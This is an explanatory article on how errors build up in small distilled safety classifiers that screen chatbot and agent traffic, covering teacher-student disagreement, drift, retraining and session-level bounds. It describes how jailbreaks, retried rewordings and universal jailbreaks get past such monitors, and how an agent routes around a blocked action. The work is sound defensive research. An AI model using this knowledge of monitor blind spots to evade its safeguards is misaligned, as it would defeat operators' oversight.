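# How errors accumulate and drift in distilled safety classifiers over long deployments

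## What a distilled safety classifier is, and four ways its errors can grow

A distilled safety classifier is a small model that imitates a larger model's judgements of what is safe or unsafe. Operators of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run such classifiers on users' messages, the model's replies, or the actions it is about to take. The larger model, called the teacher, labels the training data. The small one, called the student, then runs without the teacher, mostly on traffic that the teacher never sees. A good student has a low error rate, but it makes a great many decisions, and the conditions in which it makes them change over time.

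Developers use small models mostly to save time and computing power. Current guard models are language models that read a message alongside a list of hazards and output a verdict. They have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, while one of the paper's student models, with 66 million parameters, answers in about 24 milliseconds. Companies with plenty of specialised hardware have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

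A common arrangement is therefore a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing checks everything and a larger one checks only what the first selects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that the AI company Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the monitored model's internal activations. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the computing of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange. In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, but a harmful exchange that the first stage passes never reaches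 the larger classifier.

### From teacher to verdict

Distillation begins with unlabelled text. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B, an open guard model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. In about eight hours, it labelled roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or unsafe and gave each unsafe prompt a hazard code. They then trained six students on those labels, ranging from a word-frequency model to a language model with half a billion parameters.

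For each input the student produces a score p between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student to make the following quantity small on average, where q is the target that the teacher supplies:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

With hard labels, q is the teacher's verdict, 0 or 1. With soft labels, q is the teacher's score, so the student gets different targets for a borderline case at 0.55 and a blatant one at 0.99. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their students on hard labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a larger classifier, and found that hard labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. One possible reason comes from another field, encrypted network traffic classification. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that a teacher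 with 96% accuracy gives scores so near 0 or 1 that, without artificial softening, they carry little information beyond the label.

A student can be a probe rather than a text model, or a model that is small only compared with its teachers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use another model's activations to approximate Llama Guard 3's binary labels. The guardrail in *SafePred* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 1,500 risk predictions written by larger models.

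A threshold turns a score into a verdict, which is unsafe if the score is above the threshold and safe if it is below. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for each of seven hazard categories and counted a prompt as blocked if its score in any category exceeded 0.5. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues instead chose the threshold that made a classifier flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same threshold can produce a different flag rate on other traffic. With a threshold of 0.5, a tiny change in a score near 0.5 can flip the verdict, while a change from 0.7 to 0.95 leaves it the same.

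The student never receives the policy itself. OpenAI points out that a conventionally trained classifier has to infer the rules from examples labelled under them, and that it must be retrained when the policy changes. A distilled student is one step further removed from the policy, because its examples reflect the teacher's reading of the rules, including any misreadings.

### Error and disagreement

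The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the student and teacher give different verdicts. The student's error rate is the share on which its verdict differs from the correct label. These errors are either false positives (harmless content flagged) or false negatives (harmful content missed).

A short argument connects the two. Suppose the student is wrong about some input. Then either the teacher is wrong about it too, or the teacher is right and the two disagree. Every student error therefore falls among the teacher's errors or among the disagreements, and so

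student's error rate ≤ teacher's error rate + disagreement rate.

The bound holds regardless of how the student was trained or how the errors cluster, but all three rates must refer to the same inputs. If the disagreement rate comes from last year's test set, the bound may not hold for this month's traffic.

Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the student and teacher is right whenever they disagree. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the student is wrong, and b the share on which only the teacher is wrong. The disagreement rate is a + b, while the student's error rate is the teacher's plus a − b, so the student is more accurate than the teacher if b is larger than a. The student's error rate reaches its upper bound, the teacher's error rate plus the disagreement rate, only if b is zero, meaning that every disagreement is the student's mistake.

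A student is sometimes right when its teacher is wrong. On 600 harmless prompts that da Cruz Filho and colleagues had set aside, the teacher raised 29 false alarms and the half-billion-parameter student raised 23, so the student was right and the teacher wrong on at least six prompts. On 5,761 harmful prompts, the teacher missed 1,520 and DistilBERT, the 66-million-parameter student, missed 1,319, so DistilBERT caught at least 201 that the teacher missed. But DistilBERT also wrongly flagged 62 of the harmless prompts, including at least 33 that the teacher had passed correctly. The totals give only minimums for these disagreements because they do not show whether two models erred on the same prompts.

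High agreement with the teacher can be just as misleading. Two of the training sources in that study contain only harmful requests, but the teacher labeled about 240 of them safe. The researchers corrected or dropped those rows. A student that learned the uncorrected labels would have disagreed with the teacher less often but made more errors. The researchers also never let the teacher label the test set, because every score would then have measured agreement with the teacher instead of correctness. They warn that students inherit their teacher's blind spots, and that the corrections covered only the two that the data happened to reveal.

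### Four processes under one name

Error "accumulation" can refer to four different processes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For each process, it helps to ask whether and how the probability of an error on the next decision changes.

In the simplest case, the classifier doesn't change. It is as reliable on the hundredth decision as on the first, the decisions are independent, and errors add up only because there are more chances to make one. For example, the coding assistant Claude Code is an agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands. A classifier can approve or block those actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. That classifier is a prompted general-purpose model, not a distilled student,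 but errors add up over repeated decisions in the same way for both. Anthropic says even this rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false positive ended the session. In its design, a false positive usually leads to one retry. *FLAME* (2025), on a moderation system for chatbots, also ties cumulative false positives to the length of a chat session, and reports rates in production up to 1.8 times those in isolated testing. Differences between test and production traffic could explain part of that increase, so we can't attribute all of it to session length.

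Errors can also change what the classifier sees next. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way to do the job. If the block was a mistake, the classifier next judges an action that the agent would not otherwise have proposed. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the same loop at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, where a small classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and its explanation steers the agent's next step. The loop can help if the agent turns to a narrower action that is easier to judge, but it can hurt if the agent tries an odd workaround unlike anything in the training data. Errors make further errors more likely only in the second case, and how fast they can then grow depends on how well the system recovers from a mistake.

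Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, and the rate stayed flat however long the session had run. Human reviewers' rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that the classifier doesn't get worse simply because a session is long. But each session contained only one planted command, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after the classifier itself makes a mistake.

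In a third process, the classifier stays the same while its inputs change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023 and ran it unchanged on the rest. The detector's false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months because users took up newer attacks, not because of its own verdicts. The dataset is a reconstruction, with 3,900 jailbreaks from public collections (some sampled day by day according to their popularity on a website) and 19,650 benign queries, so the size of the rise may differ in a real deployment. The detector was not distilled, but a distilled classifier frozen after training can fail in the same way.

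The correct label for a prompt can change when policies change, although Piet and colleagues assume it never does. Gomes and McPeak revised the categories of behaviour their classifier should recognise while they were building it, and after each revision they had to relabel or rebuild their test set. A student left unchanged would have kept giving the same verdicts, including some that the revisions had made wrong.

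The last way errors can grow is through retraining. To keep up with new attacks, an operator may let the current classifier label recent traffic and train its successor on those labels. A missed attack then enters the training set as an example of harmless text. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, and its false-negative rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Most new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly, and each round of retraining slightly widened the range of attacks it could recognise. They found that the method fails on attacks of a wholly new kind. Whether errors grow from one classifier to the next therefore depends on how quickly the traffic changes relative to what the current version can recognise.

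### A running example, and the state of the evidence

A student might disagree with its teacher on 0.5% of decisions and be used for a session of 200 decisions. The disagreement rate doesn't show which model is right when they differ, whether the student errs towards blocking or passing, whether the disagreements are isolated or clustered, or whether the teacher would have faced the same 200 inputs if it had made the decisions. These details differ across the four processes.

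A session of 200 classifier decisions is realistic for an agent, though on the long side. According to Anthropic, Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and a limit of twenty makes sense only if sessions can include many decisions. Gomes and McPeak note that fixed rules settle most of an agent's actions without the classifier, so 200 classifier decisions can mean many more actions. The 0.5% error rate is an illustrative assumption, and it is low for hard material. The totals that da Cruz Filho and colleagues report imply that DistilBERT disagreed with its teacher on at least 3.7% of their test prompts, though most of those prompts were harmful by design and everyday traffic contains far more easy cases.

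Searches on this topic found no study that follows a distilled safety classifier and its teacher side by side through a long deployment. The existing evidence covers only parts of the question. Imitation learning, which studies how a learner copies an expert's decisions, provides theorems about long sequences, each with its own assumptions. Other studies compare students with their teachers on fixed test sets, which don't measure change over time. Companies have published figures from live systems, but mostly for classifiers without a teacher or as a single average. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report one flag rate for a month-long trial, without a trend.

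The closest study is Abbasi's, which tested network traffic classifiers on recorded data, not safety classifiers in live deployment. He trained a student with 101,000 parameters from a teacher about 112 times its size, at three points in 2022, and tested both on traffic recorded up to 35 weeks later. One measure was how well each model distinguished services in its training data from unfamiliar ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. He preregistered a prediction that the teacher's lead would widen over time, but it narrowed. In the longest run, the teacher fell from 0.869 to 0.784 and the student from 0.854 to 0.793, so the student finished slightly ahead. In one of the three runs, the teacher kept a small lead throughout. Meanwhile, the student's accuracy on familiar services, by a measure that weights every service equally, dropped from about 0.90 to 0.69. An operator who monitored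 only the gap between the two models would have seen it close while both were getting worse.

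## How closely a student matches its teacher

Theorems about accumulated error start from the rate at which the student and teacher disagree per decision, but few studies of safety classifiers report it. Most score each model separately against correct labels. Two models can get the same score while classifying many inputs differently, so the evidence on disagreement is mostly indirect.

### Scores on 6,361 labelled prompts

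Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 8B and its students on 6,361 independently labelled prompts, in four slices:

- a development slice of 1,585 harmful prompts, which the researchers used for choosing models
- a reference slice of 1,176 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, with between 76 and 300 prompts in each of seven hazard categories
- a stress slice of 3,000 harmful prompts with adversarial wording
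- 600 harmless prompts, many of which look like violations.

Scores on the harmful slices are macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of flagged prompts that belong to it, and recall is the share of prompts belonging to it that the model flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the seven categories' F1 scores, so a rare hazard counts as much as a common one. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers computed by resampling the test prompts 1,000 times.

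| Model | Parameters | Development | Reference | Stress | False positives on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8B | 0.545 (0.502–0.583) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (backup labeller) | 1B | 0.522 (0.478–0.561) | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5 (generative student) | 0.5B | 0.508 (0.465–0.542) | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
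| DistilBERT | 66M | 0.525 (0.482–0.562) | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 22M | 0.532 (0.491–0.565) | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| BiLSTM | about 4M | 0.451 (0.406–0.487) | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
| TextCNN | about 4M | 0.435 (0.387–0.471) | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |
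| Word-frequency model | n/a | 0.494 (0.450–0.528) | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |

The teacher outscores every student on the reference slice. DistilBERT scores higher than the teacher on the stress slice, but the intervals overlap, and the researchers claim only that it matches the teacher. The generative student's false positive rate of 3.8% is clearly lower than the 1B guard's 11.5%, but its interval overlaps the teacher's. The word-frequency model is the best student on the reference slice, but it also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, which macro-F1 on harmful prompts alone doesn't measure.

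Since every model judged the same prompts, a paired comparison would be more sensitive than a comparison of separate intervals, and it would give the disagreement rate directly. The published totals only put limits on that rate, because two models with similar catch rates can miss different prompts. Of the 5,761 harmful prompts, the generative student caught 70.8% and missed 1,683, while the teacher caught 73.6% and missed 1,520. If the student missed everything that the teacher missed, the two disagree on 163 prompts, or 2.8%. If they never missed the same prompt, they disagree on 3,203, or 55.6%. On the harmless prompts, the limits are 1.0% and 8.7%.

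The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because the models tend to fail on the same material. On the full benchmark, recall for harmful advice is near 14% for both the teacher and much smaller students. Each model therefore misses about 86% of the category, and any two must both miss at least about 72% of it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the low recall to the category's definition, which covers advice that often reads as harmless by itself.

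The students also differ from the teacher in ways that aren't visible in a block-or-pass verdict. The teacher almost always names a single hazard, while students with a separate output for each category name two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. Compressing a finished student changes it further. Storing the generative student's parameters with 8-bit precision lowered its reference score from 0.503 to 0.467, so the full-precision score doesn't describe the version an operator would run.

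### Rebalancing and deliberate disagreement

About two thirds of the training prompts are safe, and self-harm has only around 1,300 examples. To stop students from answering "safe" too often, the researchers gave extra weight to the positive examples in each category. The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. Training TextCNN without this weighting cut recall on harmful prompts from 48.7% to 26.0% and macro-F1 on the reference slice from 0.422 to 0.251. False positives also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the student flagged fewer prompts overall. This was a single run on a weak student, but the effect is far larger than the sampling noise.

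The weighting changes what the student copies. Suppose that the teacher flags a share q of some group of prompts that look alike to the student. Ordinary training pushes the student's score for the whole group towards q. With a weight of w on positive examples, training pushes it towards

wq / (wq + 1 − q),

which exceeds 0.5 once q exceeds 1/(1 + w). For self-harm, w comes to about 8, so the student learns to flag a whole group even if the teacher flags only 12% of it. Rebalancing can therefore make a student catch more harm while matching its teacher less.

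### Other teachers and students

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into a text classifier with 435 million parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, the student's F1 was 0.736 and the teacher's 0.708, but the gap was wider on three of the four. The student scored higher than the teacher on ToxicChat (0.628 against 0.486) and WildGuardMix (0.758 against 0.685), but lower on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (0.724 against 0.806) and HarmBench (0.833 against 0.855). The student learned from the correct labels in WildGuardMix's training data as well as from the teacher.

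Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report a closer match in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their teacher writes out the case for and against a prompt before classifying it. Their student, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, does the equivalent work internally and runs about 19 times faster on single requests. They trained a version on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. In all nine comparisons, the student's F1 was within 1.5 points of the teacher's (on a scale of 100), and in six it was higher. These scores still don't measure how often the student and teacher disagree.

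*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving a direct figure. It compares Llama Guard 3 8B with the 1B version, which it treats as a distilled model. On WildGuardMix's test set, only the larger model was right on 5.09% of examples. The full disagreement rate must be higher, because it also includes examples that only the smaller model got right. There must be a fair number of those, because an ideal selector that used the larger model on just that 5.09% and the smaller model on the rest reached an F1 of 0.810, compared with 0.705 for the larger model alone. Even 5.09% is ten times the 0.5% assumed in the running example, although benchmark prompts are harder than most everyday traffic.

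These disagreements also vary by type of attack. On HarmBench, the ideal selector used the larger model most often for an attack that phrases harmful requests persuasively. It used the larger model less often for GCG, a well-known attack, possibly because the smaller model's training data contained many examples of it. The average disagreement rate across attacks can therefore change considerably when attackers switch methods.

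The gap between student and teacher can also depend on the prompt template, the wording around the input. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) reports an example from chat models rather than classifiers. Before distillation, a student from the Gemma 3 family refused 10% of harmless requests with one template, while its teacher refused 32%. With another template, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%.

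### Whether students really copy their teachers

Stanton and colleagues observed in 2021 that perfect agreement between student and teacher is often neither attainable nor necessary for good performance. This challenged the common view that a student with enough data and training will eventually reproduce its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) similarly found that students of the same design as their teachers never reached 100% agreement, though those that agreed more tended to gain more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance. A student's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how closely it follows its teacher.

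Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, asked how much of a student's agreement with its teacher comes from distillation. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. In their main experiments, the student had the same architecture and starting parameters as its teacher, so an exact copy was possible in principle. On photographs of house numbers, the students that relied most on the teacher disagreed with it on 4.2% of test images, compared with 4.5% for models trained independently on the same data in a different order. Distillation had more effect on spoken commands, where it cut disagreement from 14.4% to 11.4%.

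Those tasks have many possible answers, so the percentages don't apply to a choice between safe and unsafe. But they do show that a student can fail to match its teacher even when it has capacity to spare. A student too small to copy its teacher faces a further limit, which a separate theory describes.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning a network, which shrinks it by deleting connections, could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while making it worse on a small set of unusual examples. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) similarly argues that keeping the teacher's score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded, and that developers should account for the losses that matter in the intended use. For a safety classifier, those are mainly losses on harmful inputs, which are usually rare.

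### What 99.5% agreement allows

Suppose that 1% of traffic is harmful and the student agrees with its teacher on 99.5% of all inputs. Let h be the harmful share, and let d(harmful) and d(harmless) be the disagreement rates on the two kinds of input. The overall rate is

d = h × d(harmful) + (1 − h) × d(harmless).

A student can agree with its teacher on 99.5% of inputs and still disagree on half of the harmful ones. This happens if 1% of inputs are harmful and all the disagreements fall on them, because 0.5% is half of 1%.

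A million inputs would contain 10,000 harmful ones and 5,000 disagreements. If the disagreements were spread evenly, only 50 of them would involve harmful inputs. If the teacher catches 73.6% of harmful inputs, as Llama Guard 3 8B did in the CPU study, it catches 7,360 of them. In the worst case, all 5,000 disagreements are harmful inputs that the teacher caught and the student missed, so the student catches only 2,360. In the best case, the student catches all 10,000, including the 2,640 that the teacher missed, and the remaining disagreements are harmless inputs on which the student either raises a false alarm or avoids one the teacher raised. At these rates, a 200-decision session in the running example would contain, on average, two harmful inputs and one disagreement.

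Real disagreements also occur on harmless inputs. DistilBERT disagreed with its teacher on at least 5.5% of the harmless prompts in the CPU study, many of which look like violations.

The rarer flags are, the less useful overall agreement is as a measure of how closely a student matches its teacher. Anthropic's cascade flagged only 0.05% of queries, so a program that flagged nothing would have agreed with it 99.95% of the time.

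An operator can measure agreement separately on harmful inputs, but this requires many of them. If the student and teacher agree on all n harmful inputs in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on their disagreement rate for such inputs is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the operator needs about 600 harmful inputs with no disagreements. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample needs roughly 60,000 inputs to include that many. Harmful inputs are easier to get from benchmarks, but their mix differs from that of real traffic.

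### Which mistakes a student inherits

Distillation can reduce errors overall even though students inherit some of their teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies classifiers that separate sprays of particles produced by top quarks from background. Across 30 teacher-student pairs, distillation always brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and it removed many more mistakes than it added. The exception was the top-quark sprays about which the teacher was least confident, about half of which it mistook for background. A student trained without a teacher did better on these sprays, and distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

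Mason-Williams and colleagues similarly found that when distillation clearly increased agreement, the increase was usually largest on inputs that the teacher got wrong. For one set of image classifiers, agreement on the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points, much more than on its right answers. This could be partly because independently trained models already agree on most of the inputs that a good teacher gets right, which leaves less room for an increase.

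How fast a student picks up a mistake depends partly on the training objective. Let q(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to an output v, and p(v) the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it has two directions:

forward KL = Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each output by the teacher's probability, so it is large if the student almost never produces an output that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each output by the student's probability, so an output that the student almost never produces contributes little.

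*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared forward and reverse KL in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own outputs and the teacher grades every token (a word or piece of a word). In the main task, a model had to score eight items in a list. The researchers trained teachers to stop after the seventh item about 20% of the time, a mistake the students made in at most one of 808 samples before training. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' rate of this mistake by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

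The formulas suggest why. For a choice between one mistake and one correct answer, let q and p be the probabilities that the teacher and the student make the mistake, and let logit(x) = log[x/(1 − x)]. With learning rate η, the student's logit moves at these speeds:

forward: 2η(q − p)

reverse: 2ηp(1 − p)[logit(q) − logit(p)]

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward speed is about 0.4η and the reverse speed about 0.008η, roughly fifty times slower. The researchers tested this explanation by enlarging reverse KL's training signal at that one decision to the size of forward KL's. The students then picked up the mistake in both model pairs tested. But the measured speeds didn't follow the formula, so the researchers use it only to predict the direction of change and the end point.

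Reverse KL delayed the mistake but did not reliably block it. In a run five times longer, three of eight copies of one student came to make the mistake as often as the teacher. Versions of that student that already made it in as few as 0.11% of samples learned it within the original 42 steps. Even if a short training run fails to transmit a teacher's error, an operator can't safely assume that the student is free of it.

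Li and colleagues ran their experiments on lists and database queries, not on safety classifiers. Some of the reasoning still applies, because the usual loss for training a classifier equals forward KL plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. *HarmAug* uses forward KL on the teacher's verdicts, as do Islam and colleagues, and the CPU study uses a related, weighted loss. Objectives of this kind transmitted rare errors quickly in the experiments, but no one has measured how quickly they do so in safety classifiers.

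Applying a threshold to the student's scores can remove the teacher's occasional mistakes and extend its frequent ones to whole groups of similar prompts. Suppose the teacher wrongly passes 20% of a group of harmful prompts that the student can't tell apart. The student's score for all of them settles near 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every one. If the teacher instead passes 60% of the group, the score settles near 0.4 and the student passes every one. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms, the student passes the whole group in the first case too.

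Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in one model family. When they took the student's most probable output each time, its lists looked nearly perfect, but when they sampled randomly, the student made the mistake as often as the teacher did. For a classifier, the equivalent check is to look at the scores as well as the verdicts.

Correct labels can limit the errors a student inherits from its teacher. Islam and colleagues compare the teacher's verdict on each training example with the correct label. When the verdict is wrong, they stop training the student on it and on the reasoning that led to it, and keep only a weaker signal from the teacher's arguments for each side.

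The benefit of such corrections probably depends on how many mistakes they catch. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a question requires recognising real differences between demographic groups. When they used the teacher's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.1%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected or dropped about 2,000 of some 75,000 training rows and found no clear change in their cheapest neural student. None of these methods can remove mistakes from traffic that only the teacher has labelled.

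## Errors that add up without feedback

In the simplest case, a classifier's verdicts don't affect what it sees next. This is true when the operator only records the verdicts, as is normal in a shadow deployment on live traffic, such as the month-long trial that Cunningham and colleagues ran. It is also roughly true when many unrelated users send one request each.

### From a rate to a session

Suppose a session has T decisions, and let ε be the average probability, over those decisions, that the student and teacher disagree. The expected number of disagreements is

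expected disagreements = Tε.

Expected values add whether or not the events are independent, so this formula only requires that ε be right for the inputs in question. In the running example, it gives 200 × 0.005 = 1 expected disagreement. Doubling the session length doubles that number, so there is no compounding.

The probability of at least one disagreement can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate decisions. This is called the union bound:

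P(at least one) ≤ Tε.

The union bound doesn't require independence either. It gives an upper limit of 10% for 20 decisions, but for 200 the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

If the disagreements are independent and equally likely on every decision, the student and teacher agree throughout the session with probability (1 − ε)^T, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

The probability of at least one disagreement is 9.5% over 20 decisions, close to the union bound, and about 63% over 200. Among sessions with 200 decisions, roughly 37% have no disagreement, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

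An operator needs a disagreement rate of at most 0.005%, or one in 20,000, to keep the chance of any disagreement in a 200-decision session at or below 1% without assuming that disagreements are independent. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 60,000 randomly sampled inputs with no disagreements.

The teacher's own errors add up too. The expected number of student errors in a session is at most T times the sum of the teacher's error rate and the disagreement rate. A perfect copy of Llama Guard 3 8B, which had a false-positive rate of 4.8% in the CPU study, would raise about ten false alarms on 200 similar harmless prompts.

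### Clustered disagreements

The same average rate can affect very different numbers of sessions:

| How disagreements fall | Expected number per session | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every session | 1 | 100% |
| Independently, at 0.5% per decision | 1 | 63% |
| Only in 10% of sessions, at 5% per decision | 1 | 10% |
| Only in 0.5% of sessions, on every decision | 1 | 0.5% |

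In the last row, 199 sessions out of 200 have no disagreements, and the other one has 200. This could happen if the student had never learned a language that one user in 200 wrote in. Clustering spares most sessions, which is better if one disagreement is enough to ruin a session, but worse if the damage grows with the number of wrong verdicts one person receives.

Differences in disagreement rate between sessions lower the share of sessions affected. Let R be a session's disagreement rate, which varies between sessions with mean ε, and suppose disagreements within a session are independent. The share affected is then 1 − E[(1 − R)^T], which is never more than 1 − (1 − ε)^T. Differences between decisions in the same session raise the share. If every session contains four hard decisions with a 25% chance of disagreement each, and the student always matches the teacher on the other 196, about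 68% of sessions are affected instead of 63%.

Clustering also makes the average disagreement rate harder to measure. An operator who checks 100 sessions reviews 20,000 decisions and, if disagreements are independent, can expect to find about 100 of them. If all disagreements fall in 0.5% of sessions, the operator has a 61% chance of finding none. The number of sessions in a test can therefore matter more than the number of decisions.

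Some evidence suggests that failures cluster in the same conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested chat models, not classifiers, in 4,000 three-turn conversations about self-treatment. The models gave unsafe answers in 26.4% of first turns, 63.0% of second turns and 53.1% of third turns. If those failures were independent, about 87% of conversations would contain at least one. Only 71.6% did, which is not far above the minimum possible, 63.0%, the share with an unsafe second answer. Some of this clustering comes from pooling models with very different failure rates.

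In the available evidence, classifiers' false alarms vary by subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method of training classifiers on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. These classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A chemistry student who uses such a system every day will probably get more false alarms than average, while many other users get none.

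Assuming that outcomes are independent can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model of a scientific process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process needed ten such answers and the outcomes were independent, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. If a single method worked either on every step or on none, the chance would be 60%. The researchers acknowledge that independence is a simplification. The assumption fails badly for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field.

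### Users who retry

An average disagreement rate describes inputs from a particular source, such as last month's traffic. A user who keeps rewording a refused request is a different source, and the average doesn't limit how often that user succeeds. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on only one input in a million, always on variants of one unusual phrasing. A user who finds that phrasing can send it 200 times and get 200 disagreements, although the expected number calculated from the average, Tε, is 0.0002.

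The formulas fail because they use the unconditional probability of a disagreement. When a user chooses each input after seeing the earlier verdicts, the correct probability is the one conditional on that history, which can be as high as 1. Only a guarantee that covers every possible input would bring the bound below T, and testing a sample cannot provide that guarantee.

Repeated attempts raise a user's chance of getting through at least once, even if the user learns nothing from the refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If each new attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, 16 attempts would give a user better than even odds of at least one success, and 67 would give 95%. Real attempts are not independent. A user who keeps sending near-identical requests may never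 get through, though one who learns from the refusals may need far fewer attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues measured resistance to this kind of search by paying people to attack their systems. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attack methods that extract detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production cascade (0.005 per thousand) and 13 in 695,000 on a rebuilt version of Anthropic's previous system (0.019 per thousand). These figures differ from error rates because a vulnerability is a method that its finder can reuse, not one missed input.

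The rates are also uncertain. The production cascade's rate is based on a single discovery, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the previous system's rate. Results also depend on who is searching. On an earlier version of the cascade, testers in the bounty programme found no way to get fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

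### Combining many scores into one verdict

Many classifiers score a response while the model is still writing it, often at every token, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Some learn from another guard model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier whose token labels come from a generative guard model's classifications of sampled continuations, with a language model as a second check. Because a single response can produce hundreds of scores, the operator needs a rule for turning them into one decision.

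The simplest rule is to flag a response if any token's score crosses the threshold. If each token in a harmless response had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag 1% of 100-token responses and 18% of 2,000-token responses. Scores at neighbouring tokens are strongly related because the classifier is judging almost the same text. The real increase is therefore slower, but under this rule more text can never make a flag less likely.

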